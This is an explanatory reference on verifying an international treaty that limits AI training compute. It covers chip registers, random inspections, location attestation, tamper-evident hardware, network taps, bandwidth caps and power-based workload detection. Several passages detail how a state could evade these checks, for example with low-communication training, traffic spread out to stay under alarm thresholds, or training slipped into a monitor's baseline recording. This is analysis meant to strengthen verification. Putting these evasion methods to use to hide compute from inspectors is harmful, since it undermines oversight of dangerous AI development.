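This tool could leave the smallest margin of error of all, because the chip reports on its own work and the verifier does not have to infer it from outside. But the system software would need to recognize a model or dataset that the prover had disguised, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Ansari adds that confidential computing on AI chips does not yet cover jobs spread across many chips, as all large training runs are. That finding may already be out of date, because it comes from an earlier study, which also noted that Nvidia had suggested adding this feature in its next generation of chips.

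Security is a more lasting problem. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind, sometimes with very small budgets. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who defeated a certified Intel security component in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's technologies in 2024. Some products have become more secure. iPhone owners could often bypass secure boot in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. AI chips have had less scrutiny, and their makers have commercial reasons to prioritize speed and early release over security.

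The maker usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A simpler proposal is for chips to count their own operations, which would directly measure what a compute threshold limits. According to Ansari, the H100 already contains such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults in software, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can reach them. Another design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, and each block would disable part of the chip unless the block regularly received authorization. Ansari suspects that the blocks are too small to hold defenses against physical attack.

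### Devices beside the chip

A chip-adjacent device can be slower and simpler than the AI chip it monitors, which makes it easier to secure. In the best-known design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), instructions and data pass through a secure processor on the way to and from the chip. If someone opens the tamper-proof enclosure around the processor and chip, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip.

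The secure processor could count operations, save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the prover's declarations, or encrypt the chip's traffic so that only approved chips can read it. It could also require a license that an international body renews at intervals, and slow or stop the chip if the license expires. Because the parties could change these functions through software updates, an agreement could begin with a compute threshold and add other rules later without replacing the hardware.

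Scher and Thiergart argue that if the enclosure worked as intended, the verifier might not need to know where the chips were, since they would comply with the rules anywhere. But a device that can switch off a rival's chips can be used for coercion as well as verification. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the verifier see license requests but not refuse them.

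FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but Ansari reports that they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the device would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. Funding has been small for a project of this difficulty. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 program for hardware mechanisms in general.

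### Network taps

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap copies this traffic as it passes through a cable or switch, so verifiers don't have to trust data reported by the AI chips themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, explains how taps could provide evidence while the party being inspected keeps the data.

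The tap converts each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It sends only the signed hash to the verifier, while the prover stores the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must enter the matching traffic into an isolated computer system, which checks that the traffic produces the same hashes. The system then repeats some of the computation to see whether the traffic fits the declared work, and gives the verifier an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

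Random selection keeps the verifier's workload manageable. If a prover had hidden forbidden work in 1% of the recorded intervals, a verifier who checked 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that contained it. To detect the violation, the verifier would also have to recognize the forbidden work. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because the verifier has to show that the traffic came from the declared job and from nothing else.

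Engineers also have to choose between taps that capture more traffic and taps that are easier to build. Links between chips carry around a terabyte a second, often through proprietary connections built into the same package as the chip, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Links between servers are slower and more standardized, but a tap there misses any traffic that stays inside a server. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 10 seconds, so the prover would have to keep only a sample or be able to reproduce the traffic on demand.

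Taps can also conflict with confidential computing, which may encrypt the traffic between chips. The prover would have to share a key with the analysis system or switch the encryption off during normal work. Baker and colleagues suggest using confidential computing only for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware.

The working draft aims for a system, made mostly from existing components, that states could install within weeks or months at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. It describes an architecture and invites experts to find its faults, but the engineering and adversarial testing still have to be done.

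### Power meters and other analog sensors

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as electricity use, heat and electromagnetic signals. The verifier estimates how long a declared job should take and how much power it should use, then compares these estimates with the readings. A large hidden job would make the declared work seem too slow, raise the power use, or change the pattern of the signals.

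Suppose a prover declares work that should keep 10,000 H100s busy for 60 days, but the sensors show the chips running at full power for 90. The extra 30 days amount to 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of about 10^25 operations. The prover might have hidden such a run or written inefficient software. To tell the difference, the verifier needs to know how efficiently the declared job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Honest developers complicate the estimate by repeating some calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a declared run of 10^25.

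Even a small percentage error can hide a large run in a big cluster. Baker and colleagues therefore consider external sensors best suited to the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make it possible to produce dangerous models with small amounts of hidden compute.

Power readings can also help distinguish types of work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using power readings and data on network and chip activity. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator trying to evade them. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%, which it could easily tolerate.

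One proposal is to make the sensors more reliable by adding human access. An inspector would read the code for a permitted job while recording its power use and network activity. Afterwards, the sensors would only have to detect changes in that pattern, and the inspector would return if there were any. A few days of intrusive access could thus make months of less intrusive monitoring much more informative. The inspector would still need a way to verify that the code they read was what the chips were running.

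### Why neither side can trust the hardware

All of these tools depend on hardware that at least one side has reason to distrust. The verifier may suspect that the chipmaker, under pressure from its government, has built in a backdoor that bypasses the security features. The prover may suspect that a monitoring device contains hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The United States and China would each have both suspicions about the other, and each might reject devices that the other had designed or made.

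Ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden function in a chip, because the function may stay inactive until it receives a particular signal. Baker and colleagues describe a more thorough check. The verifier selects chips at random, strips them down one layer at a time, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the procedure destroys it. The chipmaker must also disclose the design, or at least the part that handles security, and experts must confirm that the design itself contains no hidden weakness. Researchers don't yet have a reliable method for matching the images to a design at the necessary scale.

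People can provide some of the missing assurance. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally requires several people to sign off and leaves a paper trail. A government that ordered a secret change would have to involve employees who might later talk to inspectors.

Even a well-designed chip is also vulnerable once it is in the prover's building, because a state can study it for years, practice on spare copies, and use equipment that no ordinary criminal could afford. Ansari argues that this is less serious than it sounds, because extracting secrets from thousands of chips one at a time would be "economically implausible". Ansari worries more about a weakness planted at the factory, which would affect every chip in the production run. The chips should therefore be required to show evidence of tampering, as the seals on nuclear material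 do, rather than to resist it perfectly.

The cost argument is weaker against the opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind, who may spend billions of dollars on evasion. Spending one billion dollars on 10,000 chips comes to $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100 in the example above. Shortages of time, skilled staff and laboratory equipment may limit such an effort more than money would.

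*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Each side would rely on simple processors from its own suppliers, and the system would compare their results. To cheat, a prover would have to make the verifier's own hardware produce false results every time without detection, because the verifier would need to catch only one failure.

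But a mismatch would not necessarily prove cheating, because a faulty component or a software error could also cause one. A state caught cheating could also blame an accident. If the verifier treated every error as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement. The draft calls for extensive testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and for an agreed series of investigations to establish whether a mismatch was deliberate.

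### How ready are the tools?

Three studies have assessed the tools in different ways. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how many years each would take. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed unsolved problems but gave no timelines. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four classes: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, and speculative.

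| Tool | Scher and Thiergart (estimate from 2024) | Problems listed by Baker and colleagues | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location attestation | 2–4 years | None specific to location | Near-term in software; research needed for strong tamper resistance |
| Secure boot and confidential computing | Simple versions soon; at least 2 years if new, more secure chips are needed | Vetted security designs; checking chips against designs; finding disguised models and data | Commercial versions near-term; research needed for treaty use |
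| Chip-adjacent devices and network taps | 2–5 years for devices that monitor the chip's work | Building the taps; analyzing their data; tamper-proof enclosures | Research needed for FlexHEG; taps not rated separately |
| Analog sensors | Under 2 years, with temporary access to code | Building the sensors; predicting the power and time a job needs | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |

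Ansari rates human inspection of data centers as deployable now, but finds that the technical tools most useful for verifying a treaty tend to be the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or roughly five and a half to eight years in all. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make a common design harder to impose.

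By May 2026, engineers had demonstrated the simpler, software version of location attestation using timed checks on H100s. This was before the earliest date that Scher and Thiergart expected. Ansari's scale classes a mechanism with a functional prototype as currently deployable, so the software version should move up from near-term on that scale.

The same demonstrations do not show that the checks would work against a state. They used the H100, the chip whose key Scher and Thiergart doubted. Scher and Thiergart said more secure chips would take at least two years. That time has now passed, but this does not mean that such chips exist. A chip would have to survive attacks by the best-equipped laboratories, preferably including those of the rival state, before a verifier could rely on its key alone.

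### The access that the tools need

Each tool itself requires some access. The table shows what the verifier would need at three stages, assuming that the prover owns the chips and that their built-in security is not yet good enough to rely on.

| Tool | Installation | Vetting | Guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location attestation | Servers close enough to give useful timings; a register of the chips and their keys | Chip design, firmware and factory | Cameras or visits to confirm that the chip and its key are still together |
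| Secure boot and confidential computing | Approved software on every chip in the cluster | Disclosed designs; random chips to dismantle | Watch on the chips for physical tampering |
| Chip-adjacent devices | Temporary access to every existing chip, or to new ones before delivery | Processor and enclosure, by both sides | Random inspection of enclosures |
| Network taps | Access to cables and switches; an isolated system for analysis | Taps and analysis equipment, by both sides | Control of entry; constant watch on cabling and the outer perimeter |
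| Analog sensors | Access to the power supply of each rack or chip; trusted computers for analysis | Sensors, by both sides; sometimes the prover's code | Checks that nobody has moved, bypassed or altered the sensors |

The number of devices needed depends on how precise the verifier wants to be. Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

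Network taps are the clearest example of how much guarding a technical system can need. Under the working draft, the verifier would continuously monitor who enters the data center and which equipment they touch. Sensors would check for radio or sound signals that might carry data out of the building, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen components. The draft assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will be necessary for the foreseeable future, because seals alone may not stop a highly capable state.

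More secure hardware would reduce the inspectors' presence in the data center, but they would have more to do before the chips are delivered, such as studying designs, observing production and dismantling samples. A government might find that easier to accept, since the inspectors would stay away from its models and data. But the chipmaker would have to reveal more of its secrets, and if the chips came from a third country, that country would have to agree as well.

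## Can inspectors keep count of declared chips?

If governments let them in, inspectors could start counting AI chips with little more than serial numbers, seals and cameras. They would check that a state's declared chips are where it reported them, and that the chips stay there. A count doesn't show what the chips compute, and it can miss chips the state never declared.

### The register and the first count

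The procedure starts with a register that lists every AI chip by serial number, with its owner and location. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which owners report their chips to a central regulator and each sale requires a new entry. Ansari rates such a register as near-term. Baker outlines a stricter version, in which data-center chips are allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A large stock of chips anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove the owner's intent.

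Inspectors then visit the sites to check the first declarations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a visit could work for chips sold abroad by American companies. Before arriving, the inspectors would receive a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, they would count the chips and compare serial numbers with the list. Baker adds a search for unlisted chips in the building. Inspectors would compare the rooms with the building plans, look in areas that supposedly hold no chips, and watch the exits to stop staff from removing equipment before they reach it.

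The register would have to include a large stock of chips that companies bought before it existed. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, the research organization Epoch AI estimates from company reports, prices and press coverage that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025. Most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* data span a factor of about two, and the totals do not subtract retired chips. These estimates are far too imprecise for a treaty, since about 3,200 missing H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. Inspectors would need the designers' own shipping records.

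Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so they could register most of the stock from their own inventories. The rest would be harder to register. It includes chips smuggled into China, and the holders of those chips have a strong reason not to register them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) had been smuggled in by the end of 2025.

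Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. A violator who needs 3,200 H100s still needs only 3,200, however many newer chips other companies buy. If so, a verifier can't ignore old chips and register only new ones, even though the new ones will soon outnumber them. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The draft treaty also rejects voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

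### How many chips to check

Once the register exists, inspectors can check a sample. They choose serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips. Suppose the register lists N chips at a site, d of them are gone, and inspectors check n. Their chance of finding at least one missing is approximately

1 − (1 − d/N)^n

d/N is the chance that any one check selects a missing chip. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the chip is in place, and raising the result to the power n gives the chance that all n checked chips are in place. The formula allows for checking the same chip twice, which inspectors would avoid, so it slightly understates their chance of finding a missing chip.

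If 1,000 chips are missing from a site that declared 100,000, a check of one randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 such checks all find nothing wrong is about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of noticing the loss. If only 100 chips are missing, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3 × N/d checks, where N is the number of declared chips and d is the number missing.

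The table applies the formula to the numbers of H100s that could reach three common compute thresholds in 90 days. For simplicity, it treats every chip as an H100.

| Missing chips | Operations they could perform in 90 days | Checks needed at one site with 100,000 chips | Checks needed across 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 10^24 | about 930 | about 187,000 |
| 3,200 | 10^25 | about 90 | about 19,000 |
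| 32,000 | 10^26 | 8 | about 1,900 |

A careful violator would take a few chips from many places. Suppose a state has 100 sites with 100,000 chips each and removes 32 chips from every site, or 3,200 in all. Inspectors would need about 9,400 checks at any one site to have a 95% chance of noticing the loss there. If they instead spread the same 9,400 checks at random over all 100 sites, about 94 at each, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors should therefore plan their sample for the state as a whole.

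Inspectors would also have to repeat the sampling at least every quarter to catch a 90-day run before it ended. For the world's 20 million chips, that means about 75,000 checks a year under a cap of 10^25 operations and about 750,000 under a cap of 10^24. Baker reports that IAEA inspectors verify about 25,000 seals a year, and estimates very roughly that they also examine 140,000 items in nuclear inventories. The higher cap would therefore require no more checks than nuclear inspectors already make, while the lower one would require several times as many.

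These checks would interrupt some work. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips accounted for the entire world economy, the lost output would be 0.006% of the total, about three times Baker's estimate for nuclear inspections. Baker warns that all these figures are extremely rough.

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, which is more than the 320 needed for a run of 10^24 operations. The study covered a small number of chips, so the true rate may be quite different, but a state could still divert chips and report them as broken. To prevent this, operators would have to keep each failed chip until inspectors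 had seen it. Baker suggests that inspectors also watch the destruction of old chips, or that owners store them until they are obsolete. An operator might also claim that a missing chip had just left for another site. Requiring chips to stay at each site for a minimum time would rule out that excuse.

### Fakes and swapped labels

The formula holds only if inspectors recognize a missing chip when they check its place in the rack. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

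If inspectors recognize only half of the fakes, they need twice as many checks (about 600 instead of 300 in the example above), and if they recognize none, no number of checks is enough. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet, examine labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works.

For more certainty, inspectors could switch on a chip and have it sign a random number with its private key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and signatures to confirm their identity. As with location attestation, a state might have copied the key into another device. But an inspector standing beside the device could also give it a demanding calculation and time the answer, which a less powerful replica could not produce fast enough. To pass, the state would have to leave a chip of similar power in the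 rack, so it would gain little by removing the original.

Engineers may eventually be able to identify a chip without a stored key. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to an embassy or another approved office. Inspectors could examine it there with their own equipment, without entering the data center. A chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country, which is what an export regulator wants to know. A treaty verifier would learn less, because a chip from a secret site in the same country could arrive just as quickly.

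### Seals, cameras and gates

A random check shows only that a chip was present on the day of the visit. To cover the time between visits, inspectors could seal racks or stored chips, as nuclear inspectors seal stored material. Seals work best on equipment that staff rarely touch. Staff who often open servers for repairs would keep breaking the seals, so inspectors would need another record of what had happened.

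Cameras could provide that record. Data centers already have them, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would probably install their own and aim them at the chips to make sure nobody removes, adds or alters any. They estimate that arranging this would take less than a year. The host might try to replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that each camera carry a cryptographic certificate of its identity and be in view of at least one other camera. Nuclear inspectors also have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items, so a host would have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once.

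With portal monitoring, both sides would also watch everything that enters or leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in under two years, and that a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Guards would have to screen people and small packages because an AI chip fits in a bag, whereas American inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to contain a missile.

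Even imperfect screening would help, because a violator needs many chips. Suppose smugglers carried out 3,200 chips in 320 bags, and guards independently had a 1% chance of catching each bag. The chance that every bag got through would be about 4%. A single truck with a false delivery note would be a greater danger, so guards would have to open large shipments and compare the contents with the register.

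### Checks at the factory

New chips are easier to register because so few companies make them. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Three companies supply most of the high-speed memory that TSMC packages with the processors, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably prevent secret chip production for years by tracking these machines and other critical components.

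Baker describes how inspectors could detect cheating at a factory. If the owner understated its output, inspectors could detect the difference using instruments on the machines or their power supply, or records of materials purchased. To find an undeclared machine, they could search the plant and compare its rooms with the plans. Portal monitoring would detect chips leaving without an entry in the register. A secret factory would still need equipment and materials, so inspectors would also watch suppliers' sales. They could also check the number of chips against the number of memory units, since each chip design uses a fixed number of them.

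The factory count must be accurate because production is so large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. If 1% of those chips never reached the register, they would have the computing power of 20,000 H100s, six times what is needed to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

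After leaving the factory, a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data center. In a chain of custody, each company records when it receives and hands on the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears, which would give every company a reason to check its customers. Random audits would test the records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a system would take one to three years to set up, longer than the other parts of the physical route. One likely reason is the number of companies involved. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world.

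A treaty between the United States and China would also require access to factories in Taiwan, which has most of TSMC's plants and which neither country formally recognizes as a state. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too, because the Chinese company Huawei has its chips made through a separate supply chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Fewer and larger sites

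Inspectors' work would be easier if chips were in fewer places. Twenty million chips would fill 4,000 data centers at 5,000 chips per site, but only 200 at 100,000 per site. Inspectors would need the same total number of random checks, but far fewer trips, cameras and guarded gates. Scher and Thiergart point out that companies could still own and use their chips if they had to house them in approved buildings, much as cloud customers already use computers remotely.

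The industry is already building larger sites. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. But small sites remain, and a violator could still combine them for a single training run.

The MIRI draft treaty deals with this by banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies as well as the largest developers. They would have to move their chips or rent computing time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could also openly abandon the agreement and use its existing chips to advance quickly. Consolidation might make this easier, since the chips would already be together in large, well-powered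 sites.

### Counting compared with location attestation

Physical counting and location attestation would answer much the same question at very different costs to the inspected state.

| | Physical counting | Location attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Under a year for the register, inspections and cameras; under two years for portal monitoring; one to three years for chain of custody | Two to four years |
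| Cost | No published total; Baker's rough estimates suggest a burden less than ten times that of nuclear inspections, relative to the world economy | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| Intrusion | Inspectors and cameras near the chips | Reveals only a rough location |
| Speed of detection | At the next visit, or sooner with cameras and guards | Almost immediate while the chip is connected |
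| What it can miss | Convincing fakes; chips moved between visits if seals and cameras fail | Copied keys; chips in transit or storage |

The preparation times come from Scher and Thiergart, and the costs of location attestation come from Avellar and Grunewald, who are more optimistic about timing. They say the United States could introduce location attestation in about a year, and they rate it as highly effective, like on-site inspection. The estimates differ mainly because Scher and Thiergart plan for the most capable states, while Avellar and Grunewald focus on smugglers, and a method can be useful against smuggling even if some smugglers evade it.

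Avellar and Grunewald would use location checks first and send inspectors when something looked wrong. If the state might have copied the keys, inspectors would also have to keep checking chips at random, even when every chip appeared to be in the right place. Location checks could still save them work by quickly showing when a chip had moved or stopped responding. If tests later showed that the keys were secure, the verifier could make fewer visits.

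## Can inspectors tell what chips are being used for?

Even after inspectors have counted every chip, a forbidden training run can look from outside like a busy chatbot service. Inspectors can monitor switched-off chips, restrict how fast groups of chips communicate, compare power use with levels recorded during permitted work, or repeat some of the declared work themselves. Each method requires more access than the one before. Monitoring switched-off chips reveals almost nothing about the owner's business, while repeating the work requires the owner's code, data and models.

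### Chips without power

Chips without power can't be used for training or any other violation, such as running a banned model. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify a data center shutdown with less than a year's preparation. The operator would disconnect the site from its main and backup power supplies, and inspectors would check the power readings and account for any generators there. Thermal images might confirm the shutdown without a visit.

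Shutting down the chips also stops permitted work. At $30,000 per H100, shutting down a cluster of 10,000 would leave $300 million of hardware idle. If ordinary servers share the building and its power supply, their users lose service too, so Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips separately. A shutdown suits an emergency, or the first weeks of an agreement while inspectors install less drastic measures.

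Chips that could run models but not train them efficiently would avoid most of this cost. Scher and Thiergart estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to produce them. Today's inference chips are not restrictive enough, since developers can adapt some of them, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training with little effort.

### Limits on communication between chips

In a large training run, many copies of the model work in parallel. Each copy runs on a group of chips, processes a share of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then exchange these updates to keep the copies identical before starting the next step. In a chatbot service, the groups don't need this exchange because each one answers questions independently.

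An interconnect bandwidth limit uses this difference. The chips keep their fast connections within a group of, for example, 128, but special equipment caps how fast data can move in and out of the group. Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. During ordinary training, each group of 128 chips would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes a second. Answering questions would take about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less.

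For a smaller model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each training update takes up 140 gigabytes. If each chip in a group of 128 handles 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at two bytes per token, the group needs about 0.5 megabytes a second for text. A cap of 5 megabytes a second in each direction would allow ten times that much. But one exchange of updates would take about 8 hours, and a training run with 100,000 exchanges would take about 89 years. If each step processed 24 million tokens, the run would require 10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100s with normal connections could finish in three days.

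Inspectors could enforce the cap without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment with a physical switch between fast and slow modes, which inspectors could check through cameras and site visits. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough to join a group to a distributed training run. A metal enclosure around each group could block radio signals. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this arrangement would take less than a year to prepare.

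The cap would also slow the loading of models. The 70-billion-weight model would take 8 hours to load. Scher and Thiergart propose a stricter cap of 1 megabit (0.125 megabytes) a second, under which Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. They would therefore allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. A violator could use the same openings to exchange updates. Inspectors could reduce this risk by opening only the inward connection, because a model only has to enter the group.

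Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on four A100 chips in two servers. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes, and video generation used less. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might leave room only for text, and these results ease that concern. However, the servers received just one image request every two seconds, and a large image service might need a higher cap. The test is also weak evidence about security, because the monitoring software ran on the machines of the operator, who could easily falsify its reports.

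Even a perfectly enforced cap does not restrict what happens inside a group. At the speed assumed throughout this reference, 128 H100s could perform 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days and reach 10^24 in seven and a half months. Inspectors also can't tell from the cap which model a group is running. The cap would barely affect a text service, but permitted training runs, weather simulations and other jobs that spread over many groups would need uncapped chips, which inspectors would have to verify in another way.

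### Training that communicates less

A violator can adapt to the cap by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their results. If the groups in the example exchanged updates once every 500 steps, they would need 200 exchanges instead of 100,000, and the exchanges would take about 65 days instead of 89 years.

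Researchers have improved these methods quickly, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the update in parts while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) can combine different types of chip and keep training when some fail. The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. Its developers compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the lowest proposed cap.

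The table shows how long the exchanges in the 70-billion-weight example would take if a violator used these methods.

| How the groups exchange updates | Cap of 5 megabytes a second | Cap of 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| In full, after every step | 89 years | about 3,500 years |
| Compressed 146 times, after every step | 7 months | 24 years |
| In full, every 500 steps | 65 days | 7 years |
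| Compressed 146 times, every 500 steps | 11 hours | 18 days |

The bottom row assumes that the two savings multiply. Scher and Thiergart think they probably would, but the evidence for waiting as long as 500 steps comes mostly from small models. In the experiments they cite, a model with 150 million weights trained about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges, while one with 1.1 billion weights did somewhat worse. Under Rahman's formula, a model with 250 billion weights would lose about 13% of its effective compute. Averaging the work of many groups can reduce effective compute much more, by 10% to 85% in the runs Rahman simulated. A state could make up for such losses with more chips or more time.

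When Scher and Thiergart proposed their cap of 1 megabit a second in 2024, they allowed for methods that reduced traffic by a factor of 10,000. The combination in the bottom row reduces it by a factor of 73,000. With that combination, the forbidden run would take about six times as long as with normal connections, far less than the hundredfold slowdown they wanted. The cap could not go much lower, because the text service in the example would already have to compress its tokens to a quarter of the size assumed above to stay under it.

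Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every proposed threshold with small clusters linked over the internet. Slower connections can still make a violation more expensive. When Rahman cut the bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits a second, the cost of the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 operations rose from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

Inspectors might also recognize low-communication training by its bursts of network traffic. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with 8 billion weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which their monitor flagged. A more careful operator could avoid these bursts by sending each update slowly. The monitor also raises an alarm when traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour, but a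 16-gigabyte update could stay below that limit if the operator spread it over a little more than 8 hours.

Splitting the model itself between groups looks less promising for a violator. Each group would hold some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next group. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cap of 1 megabit a second would limit such a training run to 12.5 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Compressing the results 100-fold would still leave the run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

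### Comparing power use with permitted work

Power readings can reveal something about what a group of chips is doing. One approach is to teach software to recognize training in general. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used measurements of the current that a chip draws, while *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips themselves. The software classified ordinary workloads with 97% accuracy in the first paper and 98% in the second.

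Both teams also tried to hide training. Ansari had found that nobody had done this systematically. The most effective disguise was to mix inference with training that updated a small add-on to the model and left most of the weights unchanged. The detection rate fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98% with a second test that looks for individual updates.

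Inspectors can also make the opposite error and mistake innocent work for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which five workloads that trained no model looked like training in at least 97% of cases. One was inference on requests that arrived at regular intervals.

The other approach is to compare later readings with a baseline that inspectors recorded while examining the code of a permitted job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The software learned only from recordings of permitted inference and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with permitted inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically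 within three seconds.

The result depends heavily on the recording. When the recording omitted a permitted activity, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip performed it, so inspectors would notice the mistake. A dishonest operator could do more harm by secretly training a model during the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training made the monitor miss one disguised run completely, and it raised no alarms on permitted work that might have revealed the fault.

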